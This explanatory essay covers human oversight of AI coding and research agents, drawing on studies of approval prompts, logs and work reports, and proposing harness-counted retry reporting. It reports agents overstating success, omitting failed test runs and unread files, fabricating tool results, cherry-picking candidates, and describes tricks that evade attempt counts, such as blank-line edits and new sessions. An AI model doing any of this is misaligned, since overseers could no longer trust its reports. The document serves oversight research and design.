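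The evidence on approval prompts does concern agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

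Anthropic published these figures to argue for its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Some of the decline may also have occurred because people who approve quickly get through more prompts, so they made up more of the testers who got past 50. Even so, most testers approved a dangerous command when the work couldn't continue until they responded, so reviewers seem unlikely to catch much in a log they can leave unread without anyone noticing.

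Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex. A plan probably needs changing more often than a single command does, which makes the rejection rates for plans and commands hard to compare. A plan also gives the user a choice about the direction of the work, unlike a request to allow another file search.

Reviewers have less time as agents produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double its output with AI. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its code changes as AI-authored, and the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes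 a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

These figures don't prove that reviewers stopped reading the changes, because someone can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted also did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects never lead to a revert. Among changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review, so the shortage of reviewers' time affected everything they had to review.

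Open-source AI projects show a similar gap, though its cause is less obvious. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed changes with detectable AI involvement less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific accounts caused it.

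### What full logs are good for

A full log is still useful. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that only the log shows how an agent achieved its result. An agent that fixes a bug may have understood it, or may have copied the fix from a later version of the code that someone left accessible. The final code could be identical in both cases.

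The researchers demonstrated the method on τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, particularly those where more capable agents did worse. Language models then read the logs and judged whether the benchmark should have marked the answer correct, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty, with contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Removing these tasks roughly doubled the average score, from 20.8% to 40.0%, so faults in the test had caused many of the agents' apparent failures.

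These researchers, though, started from a specific suspicion, had software do most of the reading, and checked the results, rather than reading the logs from end to end. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that language models are imperfect judges and that repeated passes over million-token logs are expensive. They want evaluators to write a precise definition of the behaviour they're looking for and to test the software's labels against human ones. This approach suits someone evaluating many runs better than an engineer who has to approve one repair quickly.

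The engineer can still run a text search if they know what to search for. A search for failed tests would find the two failures in seconds. A search for "timeout" would also find the changed setting, but it would be mixed in with the 23 irrelevant network timeouts.

Spot checks have a similar weakness. If the engineer reads a random 5% of the payment log, which takes about 37 minutes, they have a 5% chance of seeing any one short entry. Suppose three entries matter: the failed tests, the deferred tag and the changed setting. If they are far apart, the chance of seeing at least one is about 14%. The engineer would do much better to pick a claim from the work report, such as "tests pass", and look up the part of the log that should support it. Random checks make more sense across many runs, where they can reveal a habit like rerunning tests until they pass.

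A log can also settle a dispute long after the decision. If customers report double charges again next month, the shop can find out what the agent tested and when it changed the timeout setting. Some disputes need more than a record of actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows the agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. The paper also warns that keeping everything can expose private data and credentials to people who don't need them, and calls for a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

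The most direct test of whether a full log helps a reviewer find defects used AI reviewers instead of people. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had coding agents produce 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks. Other agents reviewed the code with or without the log, and the researchers scored their reviews against 882 known problems, which a model had identified by comparing each solution with a reference version.

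In one case, the log showed a reviewer where to look for a defect in the finished code. An agent was adding a feature to a Python library that converts data from one type to another, and it noted in its log that the new code would still apply users' custom conversion rules. The reviewer wrote a short test to check this and found that the new code did not apply a custom rule.

Giving AI reviewers the full log helped only modestly on average. They found 23.0% of the known problems without the log and 25.9% with all of it, and the full log helped in only four of the six combinations of coding agent and review tool. Four methods that selected or organised the log's contents, or guided how reviewers used them, all did better, and the best reached 30.4%. AI reviewers don't get bored or run short of time, so human impatience can't be the whole problem, and something about the raw log itself makes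 the useful parts hard to use.

### Being available and being read

Even when the log is attached to the work report, the engineer has to open it, find the right entry and realise that it matters before it can change their decision.

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) offers some evidence on the first step. It describes a tool that explains security warnings to programmers, showing a concise explanation and offering a deeper one on request. Only 6 of 16 participants opened the deeper one, 12 times in all. The researchers conclude that the concise version was usually enough. That may be right, but click counts don't show whether a reader had learned enough or didn't know what they were missing. Participants made more use of links from steps in the explanation to the code they described. Eleven of the 16 used these links, 106 times in all.

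How easily reviewers find the right entry in a log depends on how the log is presented. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about ten recorded segments of agent work, such as where an error had occurred. They were faster and more accurate with a visual display of the steps than with the agent's ordinary terminal output. However, these participants had a specific question to answer, unlike a reviewer who thinks the work is fine.

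In *Bulldozers in the Forest*, the blogger paddo (2026) describes a software team that invited everyone, including an outside vendor, into a project tracker with hundreds of tickets, most of them filed by paddo and their agents. Paddo writes, "All of it was honest. None of it was readable." Nobody could tell whether the project was on track. This is one person's account of one project, but the same could easily happen with logs.

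Attaching a log can also shift the blame to the engineer. If the payment repair goes wrong, the shop can point out that the engineer had the complete record, even though reading it would have taken 12.5 hours. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that the usual practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". One line in the work report about the two failed test runs would at least give the engineer a reason to open the log and a place to start.

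## Which failures do short summaries leave out?

Most engineers would read the work report before the log. For the payment repair, the agent might have written, "I rewrote the code that handles repeated payment requests. The full test suite passes." Both sentences are true, but they leave out the two failed test runs, the changed timeout setting and the unique tag, the three things in the log that matter most to the engineer's decision.

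A 100-word report on a 180,000-word log omits more than 99.9% of it, and the engineer wouldn't want to read about the 23 network timeouts. But the agent that did the work usually also chooses what to omit, and the engineer can't see what it left out. If the report omits two failed test runs, it looks the same as a report on a run in which no test failed.

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement:

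| Sentence in the work report | What is wrong with it | What could expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| "The test suite passed on the first run." | It is false. | A search of the log for test runs |
| "The repair prevents every double charge." | The run doesn't establish it. | Asking which test covers each case |
| "The test suite passes." | It is true, but the same code failed twice before. | Nothing in the sentence suggests a check |

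An engineer who reads a false or unsupported claim at least knows what to look up. This also makes such claims easier to study than omissions, and researchers know much more about them.

### Claims the log doesn't support

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and agents in public software projects. They compared 435 sampled work reports with the records of the preceding work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

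They also classified the errors in 339 other claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success, for example by calling unfinished work complete. Other errors included misreporting what the agent had observed, giving faulty technical explanations, and crediting evidence to the wrong component or version. Some claims contained more than one type of error. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a similar mix-up in papers by research agents, and separates invented numbers from real ones that the agent attached to the wrong experiment. An agent presumably has more numbers to mix up when a run includes many discarded candidates.

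In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change awaiting review. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main project instead of the contributor's copy, which held the pull request's branch. The user found out only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

In another case, the agent ran a code checker but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". That left one line, a count of 236 files checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the tool can print this line alongside error messages. The filter would have removed any such messages.

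Sorting out a challenged claim took 4.3 more user turns on average and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures include finishing or repairing the work, so the false report didn't cause all of the extra effort.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that checks each claim in a report against the log. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, which accounts for missed claims and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The detector's underlying model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to find them. They warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

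This check would be useful for the payment report, but it would probably accept "The test suite passes", because the last run did pass. A detector that checks a report claim by claim can't detect what the report leaves out. The 37.24% likewise counts false and unsupported claims, not omissions. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour leaving things out.

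### Silence about a gap

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, did measure silence separately, though for unread files rather than failed attempts. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review. A file counted as read if even one distinctive line had reached the model. Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. The table shows how agents reported those incomplete reviews, overall and for two contrasting models.

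| Incomplete reviews by | Claimed to have read everything | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of any model, so it would rank as the most honest on a test that counted only false claims. But about 76% of its incomplete reviews misled the reader, compared with 59% of Claude Opus 5's.

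The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that did not mention their unopened files missed 42.0% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file and 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed they had. Agents that admitted leaving files unopened missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone still had to check those files.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading difficult, since simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. They used a language model to judge the reports. Omitted failed attempts are also harder to spot than unread files, because the engineer has no list of the run's attempts to check the report against, as the researchers had for files.

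*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring omitted failures. A judging agent examined the full records of 800 research runs, including code and data. In 78.1% of the runs, it found that the research agent had exaggerated its findings "while concealing negative results or failed iterations". This category combines exaggeration with concealment, and the paper's example is mostly exaggeration. In that example, an agent announced a 9.8-fold improvement in an image detector whose accuracy score had risen from 0.015 to 0.15, but a usable detector needs a score well over 0.5. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, but the paper gives no agreement figures for individual categories. The study therefore doesn't show how often agents leave failed attempts out of otherwise accurate reports.

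Another of these runs comes closer to a pure omission. The agent's headline was that no model exceeded 85% accuracy on its simulated data, but a model had reached 100% on an earlier version of the simulation with stronger signals. Someone who saw only the headline would not know that the agent had made the data harder, and so would have no reason to ask why.

A summary can also leave out a failure that the full report describes. One agent tested whether a simple model could predict a building's heating and cooling needs better than a neural network, and found that the simple model's errors were 22.4% lower. In the review section of its report, the agent wrote that the neural network was "almost certainly broken", which made the comparison "uninterpretable", but it left the 22.4% figure in the opening of the abstract. Anyone who shortens such a report by keeping only its opening will leave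 out the warning. Fei and colleagues found that agents had identified a severe flaw and delivered the work without correcting it in 82.5% of runs.

### Failures that don't look like failures

Agents are more likely to report a failure when the tool's response clearly signals it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents invented a result in only 11% to 15% of runs where a tool denied permission or required a login. When a tool returned incomplete or misleading data without an error, agents usually accepted it after retrying once or not at all, and they invented a result in 27.8% of those runs. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) also found that the main influence was whether the tool's response signalled the failure. Adding one sentence naming a failure state to the agent's instructions reduced dishonest answers about tenfold.

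Agents don't always report a clear obstacle honestly, though. In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), six of seven models replaced a required call to an online service with a mock one. One agent, which had no access key, made up a complete response with a plausible message number and usage statistics, then delivered its analysis as if the call had succeeded. The payment agent behaved better when it dropped the unique tag because it lacked a credential, but an engineer who reads only the short report can't tell that it ever considered the tag.

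The changed timeout setting is probably the failure most likely to be left out. It produced no error message, and the agent may never have recognised it as a failure. In that case, telling the agent to report all failures wouldn't help much, but comparing the shop's settings before and after the run would reveal the change.

Agents' admissions of failure are usually reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on building and improving other agents with the records of their work. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record, while all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. One of the nine also left out four regressions (cases where the delivered version did worse than before) that the agent itself had recorded. An engineer with little time should therefore check claims of success first.

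### Showing only the best candidate

Some research agents produce several candidate experiments, score them and write up the winner. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how two of these systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, choose the winner.

Machine-learning researchers normally build a model on training data, compare versions on validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. If they instead pick the version with the best test score, that score overstates how well the version performs, just as the best score among 20 identical programs overstates how well those programs perform.

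Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah took 20 projects with five candidates each, ranked from best to worst on all their scores. They inverted the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the inverted ones. In the table, "best" and "worst" refer to training and validation scores, which stayed the same.

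| System | Chose the best, original scores | Chose the best, inverted scores | Chose the worst, original scores | Chose the worst, inverted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0% | 49.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Many of these choices clearly depended on test scores, especially in The AI Scientist v2. Real candidates rarely have such contradictory scores, so the distortion is probably smaller in ordinary use. It is also most harmful when the paper leaves out the other candidates. A reader who saw all five would be suspicious of one with poor validation scores and an excellent test score, but if the paper reports only the winner's test score, it looks like a success.

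The researchers also found omissions they hadn't set up. In another experiment, they secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a sound method should score at most about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those three runs and two others, it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

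Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether an auditor could catch such problems from the paper alone. They had a language model look for four kinds of flaw, using 200 projects for each kind, half of them flawed. The model was right 51.4% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. For selective reporting, the logs and code raised the share of flawed projects it detected from 32% to 67%, while false alarms rose only from 25% to 27%.

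The auditor gained much more from the logs than the AI code reviewers did in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. One likely reason is that those reviewers were looking for defects in code they could already see, while the evidence of selective reporting is mostly in the discarded results. The auditor also knew which flaw to look for.

These results don't show how well a person would do. Both systems are from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers planted some of the flaws by editing code and logs. Even with everything available, the auditor missed a third of the selective reporting. Its false alarms would also be a bigger problem where selective reporting is less common. If one project in ten reported selectively, nearly four in five of the auditor's alarms would be false.

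### Agents that gave up their best claims

Some newer agents have been more candid. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result, although seven of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent also reported a negative result.

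Three runs are too few to show how agents usually behave. These agents also knew they would be graded as if by conference reviewers, and AI reviewers repeatedly criticized their work during the runs, which doesn't happen to most agents doing routine work. Still, the runs show that agents don't always write a flattering report after a long, difficult project.

Checking within the run may have helped. The main agents gave parts of the work to subagents. In five cases a subagent made up or misrepresented results, but the main agent had instructions to double-check and caught all five before the final draft. Delegation without such checks can leave gaps unreported. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, the agents opened more files, but 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews still didn't disclose that they were incomplete. Like the engineer, a main agent that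 relies on a subagent's summary can miss failures the summary leaves out.

The candid papers were also hard to use. One reviewer called the writing heavily hedged, "often to the point of obscuring what was actually done and found". The other objected that the agent had concluded no useful signal existed after a few had failed. In both projects, the agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. A reviewer who reads that an approach failed also needs to know how thoroughly the agent tested it.

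## How should attempts and retries be counted and reported?

An ordinary work report has no fixed place for failed test runs, so an agent can leave them out without the engineer noticing. If the report has a required line for how often the submitted code failed its tests, the engineer will see a blank when the agent omits the number.

Five counts cover most of what a reviewer could use.

| Required count | Rule for counting | Who or what supplies the number |
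|---|---|---|
| Candidates tested | Each distinct version that reached a check, including the submitted one | The harness, by comparing the files at each check |
| Checks on the submitted candidate | Every run of every check on that exact version, with the results in order | The test software, through the harness |
| Automatic retries | Repeats that a tool made by itself, grouped by cause | The tools that made them |
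| Parallel runs discarded | Other runs on the same task whose results nobody submitted | The program that starts the runs |
| Total time or cost | Everything spent on the task, including discarded work | The clock and the bill |

A zero has to appear as "0", since otherwise the reader can't tell "none" from "not counted". If the payment repair took nine hours and cost $38 (both invented), its count line would be:

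> The agent tested 6 candidates and discarded 5. The test suite failed twice on the submitted candidate, then passed with the code unchanged, and no cause was recorded. There were 23 automatic retries, all for network timeouts. No parallel runs were discarded. The total was 9 hours and $38.

The engineer can read this in about ten seconds, but it leaves out the unique tag and the changed timeout setting, which no count would include.

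### Why retries and new candidates need separate lines

A bad network caused most of the payment agent's 31 tries, a total that combines candidates, reruns and network retries, so reporting only that total makes the agent seem to have struggled more than it did. Reporting "25 retries" is also misleading, because it hides the two failed test runs on the submitted code.

Those two failed runs are also much stronger evidence against the submitted code than the five discarded candidates, so they need a separate line.

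Results should appear in the order the runs happened. If the runs are independent, "failed, failed, passed" and "passed, failed, failed" are equally strong evidence about the code. But the first sequence shows that the agent stopped as soon as it got a pass. It also fits an outage that ended before the third run, which the engineer can check.

### Why the harness should do the counting

The studies of unread files and unsupported claims found that agents leave things out of their reports, but even an honest agent would get these numbers wrong. In a long run, the software often condenses the early history to make room for new text, so by morning the model may no longer have the first two candidates in its context. It may never have received any record of the 23 network retries, because the tool made them and returned only the final answer.

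The harness can distinguish reruns from new candidates by taking a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents of the files, each time a check starts. A repeated fingerprint means a rerun. The fingerprint should also cover settings and installed software where possible, or the harness will record "unchanged" when the agent has altered only those.

Attempts have to be counted by the test software, which starts again on every run, because a count of commands can miss retries. An agent can write a one-line script that reruns the test suite until it passes, and the harness will record a single successful command.

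The harness's numbers come without an explanation. The agent can add one, such as "the provider's test system was down until 3 a.m.", as long as the engineer can see that the numbers came from the harness and the explanation from the agent.

### Retesting rules in drug laboratories

Drug laboratories have the same problem when a sample fails one test and passes a second. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) objects to "testing into compliance", in which a company repeats a test until it gets a pass and then disregards the failures without scientific justification. The guidance is mostly advice rather than law, but it cites binding regulations, including one that requires companies to investigate every out-of-specification result, even if they reject the batch.

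The laboratory first looks for a mistake of its own, such as a spilled solution or a faulty instrument. If it finds clear evidence of one, the retest result replaces the original, but the laboratory keeps the original data and records an explanation. If it finds none, it has no scientific basis for discarding the failure in favour of a later pass. It should then report all the results, and the quality unit should consider them all before deciding on the batch.

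The company should also set the maximum number of retests in advance, in a written procedure, and not change it based on the results. FDA doesn't specify a number, because a more variable test may need more retests. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation.

A similar limit might allow the payment agent two reruns on unchanged code. That would have allowed exactly what the agent did, so a limit is no substitute for reporting every result.

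The FDA warns against averages for the same reason. Suppose a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which is within the limits, yet the retests tend to confirm that the batch is too weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they suggest the measurements are unreliable. In a report on an agent's work, "pass rate 33%" would similarly hide the order of the results and when the attempts stopped.

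A company can sometimes release a batch despite a failed test. In FDA's example, a first result of 89.5% is followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. A full investigation finds no laboratory error and nothing unusual in production, and the other tests agree with the retests. The company might then release the batch. Eight more passes on the payment repair would be similar evidence, but few software teams know how often their test suite fails on good code, whereas a laboratory knows how much its validated method varies.

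### "Flaky" labels in test software

Test software labels a test "flaky" if it fails and then passes on the same code. Playwright, Microsoft's tool for testing websites, can retry failed tests automatically. It lists a test as "passed" if it passed the first time, "flaky" if it failed and then passed on a retry, and "failed" if it never passed. Bazel, Google's build tool, also marks a test as flaky if it needed more than one attempt to pass.

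These labels would help an engineer and require no extra work from the agent, but they cover only the retries that the tool made itself. The payment agent ran the whole suite three times, and the third report would show "passed" with no trace of the first two runs, so the harness has to connect the three reports.

The word "flaky" also suggests that the test is at fault, when the fault may be in the code. If code charges a customer twice only when two requests arrive at nearly the same moment, a working test will fail on some runs and pass on others. Reporting just the sequence of results is safer because it doesn't imply a cause.

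### Correcting a score for the number of tries

Finance has a formula that turns a count of tries into a correction. Traders test strategies on past prices and often compare them by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe investment divided by the variability of the returns. Someone who tests enough worthless strategies will find one with an excellent ratio. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2014), Bailey and López de Prado calculate the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

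H = σ·[(1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the strategies tried, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The bracketed term approximates the integral given earlier for the best of N equally good variants. For 100 tries it comes to 2.53, and the exact value is 2.51.

The deflated ratio is then the confidence that the chosen strategy truly beats H:

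Φ( (S − H)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − g·S + (k − 1)·S²/4) )

S is the strategy's own Sharpe ratio, T is the number of returns, g is their skewness (how lopsided they are) and k is their kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). S, H and σ must be for the same period as each return, such as a day.

In the paper's worked example, an analyst finds a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over five years of daily data. The annual Sharpe ratios of the strategies tried have a variance of 0.5, and the returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. Only the number of tries changes in this table.

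| Strategies tried | Annual ratio expected from the best worthless one | Confidence that the chosen one beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 1.11 | 99.4% |
| 46 | 1.59 | 95% |
| 100 | 1.79 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 64% |

An investor who requires 95% confidence would accept the strategy after 46 tries but reject it after 100, even though its record is the same in both cases. An investor who doesn't know the number of tries can't correct for it.

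The formula suits agents that tune something, such as a forecasting model, to improve a score better than it suits agents that have to pass a test. It needs the spread of the discarded scores as well as their number, so the harness should keep every score. It also assumes that the tries are independent. For M tries with an average correlation of ρ, Bailey and López de Prado suggest using ρ + (1 − ρ)·M as the number of independent tries, which makes 100 strategies with an average correlation of 0.8 equivalent to about 21 independent ones.

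### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

In September 2026 AGMAI, a group of mathematicians, proposed a similar count for AI companies. Its paper *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* recommends that a company releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and state how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. It also recommends that the company publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result.

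A week later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the group's recommendations, and the company disclosed how many problems it had tried. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results.

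Dividing the 722 papers by 4,000 gives 18%, but this isn't a success rate, because one family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which is closer to a success rate but still not exact. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems too, and some of the published families contain progress rather than a full solution.

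If the checking program Lean has accepted a proof, the 3,600 or so problems the model failed to solve don't affect whether that proof is correct. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had such a proof. For the rest, the number of problems tried matters. Suppose the model's own checking lets through a faulty proof for 1% of the problems it can't solve. With 3,600 failures, that makes 36 faulty proofs, whereas if the model had tried only 400 problems and solved 372, there would probably be none.

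The real rate seems to be lower. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day over a single sign error and revised 14 others, one only to correct a citation. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi argues that the model's checking must be pretty good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake.

Counting the unsolved problems also changes the estimate of how much time the results took. OpenAI said the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, the whole exercise took 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each family. The failures may have taken more or less time, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company released neither the computing time for each problem nor the prompts.

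Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems themselves. A list, unlike a total, would let mathematicians judge whether the problems were comparable. Several mathematicians also suggested that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had thought of some of the questions. If so, the denominator would depend partly on which problems the model selected to try.

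An earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, presented "a selection of ten results" in August. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many. The release also put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison took this as the price of each result, but OpenAI's wording reads more naturally as the total for all ten. Reports therefore have to specify what a cost covers.

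Parallel runs also need careful counting. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the agents divided the work on one proof, they made up a single run. If each worked alone and one succeeded, the reviewer should see a count of about 9,999 discarded runs.

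### What counts as an attempt

The choice of unit can greatly change a figure. The UK AI Security Institute tested nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each model had ten attempts at each task, making 6,390 in all. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). The agent could submit any number of flags within an attempt.

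The institute's "attempt" was therefore a whole run, which could contain any number of wrong answers. One model called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 runs, or about 85 times per run. Its success rate could be calculated over 71 tasks, 710 runs or about 60,000 submissions.

The largest of these numbers includes refusals as well as guesses, because this model often used the submission tool to enter some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" again and again. The harness counted the calls correctly, but somebody had to read a few to learn that they were refusals. The discovery changed the conclusion, because the institute couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

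Unlimited submissions probably inflated the scores very little, because a flag is normally too long to guess. On a multiple-choice test, unlimited submissions would let any agent that kept guessing get every answer right.

Repeated runs make more difference. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten runs. An agent with a 10% chance of success in each run has a 65% chance of solving a task at least once in ten runs, so "solved at least once" can't be used to predict whether one overnight run will succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* adds that an average pass rate doesn't explain why runs failed.

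### How counts mislead

Attempts should be counted per assigned task, across every session and sub-agent that works on it. Otherwise, the easiest way to lower the count is to start again. If the payment agent had closed its session after the fifth candidate and produced the sixth in a new one, a per-session counter would show one candidate. Handing each version to a different sub-agent would have the same effect. People can also lower the count by giving an agent the same repair on three nights and passing on only the third night's report.

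Near-duplicates distort the count in both directions. Twenty versions that differ in one number can look like a thorough search. An agent can also insert a blank line before rerunning a failed suite. The edited version gets a new fingerprint, so if it passes, the report will show a new candidate that passed on its first run. The harness could expose this by reporting how much the submitted version differs from the last one that failed, which in this case would be one blank line.

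Some trials never reach a check that the harness records. The agent can copy the important tests into a scratch file, run that file 40 times, and then run the official suite once. Programmers often do this for good reasons, but the resulting "1 run, passed" is weaker evidence than it appears, because the agent has already used 40 runs of much the same tests to select its code.

A model can also consider 50 repairs in its reasoning and write only one. This is mostly harmless when a test suite checks the repair, because an idea the model rejected without testing had no chance to pass by luck. It is more serious in data analysis, where an agent that has looked at the data can work out which exclusions would favour its hypothesis and then run a single analysis. A count of one therefore doesn't show that the agent chose the analysis in advance.

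A count of attempts also leaves out human help. First Proof is a set of research problems whose rules forbid mathematical hints from people. According to siliconreckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising in earlier attempts. Those later attempts were neither independent of the earlier ones nor entirely the model's own work.

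An engineer who reads "6 candidates" may not know whether that is a lot. Once the shop has records of enough similar runs, the report could print the usual figure beside the count, such as "6 (median for payment repairs: 2)". This comparison can be informative. Most of the UK AI Security Institute's runs contained between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes, so a long run was a sign of trouble on those tasks.

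The test suite also needs a baseline, which the shop can get by running the suite 50 times on code it knows is good. Two failures on the submitted repair are alarming if the suite passes 48 of those runs, but they mean much less if it passes only 30.

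## Which abandoned approaches should be flagged, and what should each entry say?

The count line for the payment repair leaves out the unique tag and the changed timeout setting, so each needs its own short entry.

A work report can't have an entry for everything the agent dropped. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent carried out 28 research runs of about 84 minutes each. On average, it listed 22.2 options per run as deferred and 6.2 as ruled out. At 25 words per option, these entries would add about 700 words to the report, and an overnight run could easily produce more.

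### Five tests for flagging

No published standard covers which abandoned approaches to flag for a reviewer. The five tests below are a proposal based on the decisions a reviewer has to make, and nobody has tried them on real work reports.

| Test | Applied to the payment repair |
|---|---|
| Would the reviewer have expected this approach? | Yes for the unique tag, which is a standard way to stop double charges. Without an entry, the engineer can't tell whether the agent thought of it. |
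| Does its failure count against the submitted work? | Possibly. Suppose the fourth candidate charged twice when two requests arrived at the same moment, and the sixth handles such requests in the same way. |
| Did it leave side effects? | Yes for the candidate that changed the timeout setting. |
| Did the agent defer it without finding evidence against it? | Yes for the unique tag, because the agent only lacked a credential. |
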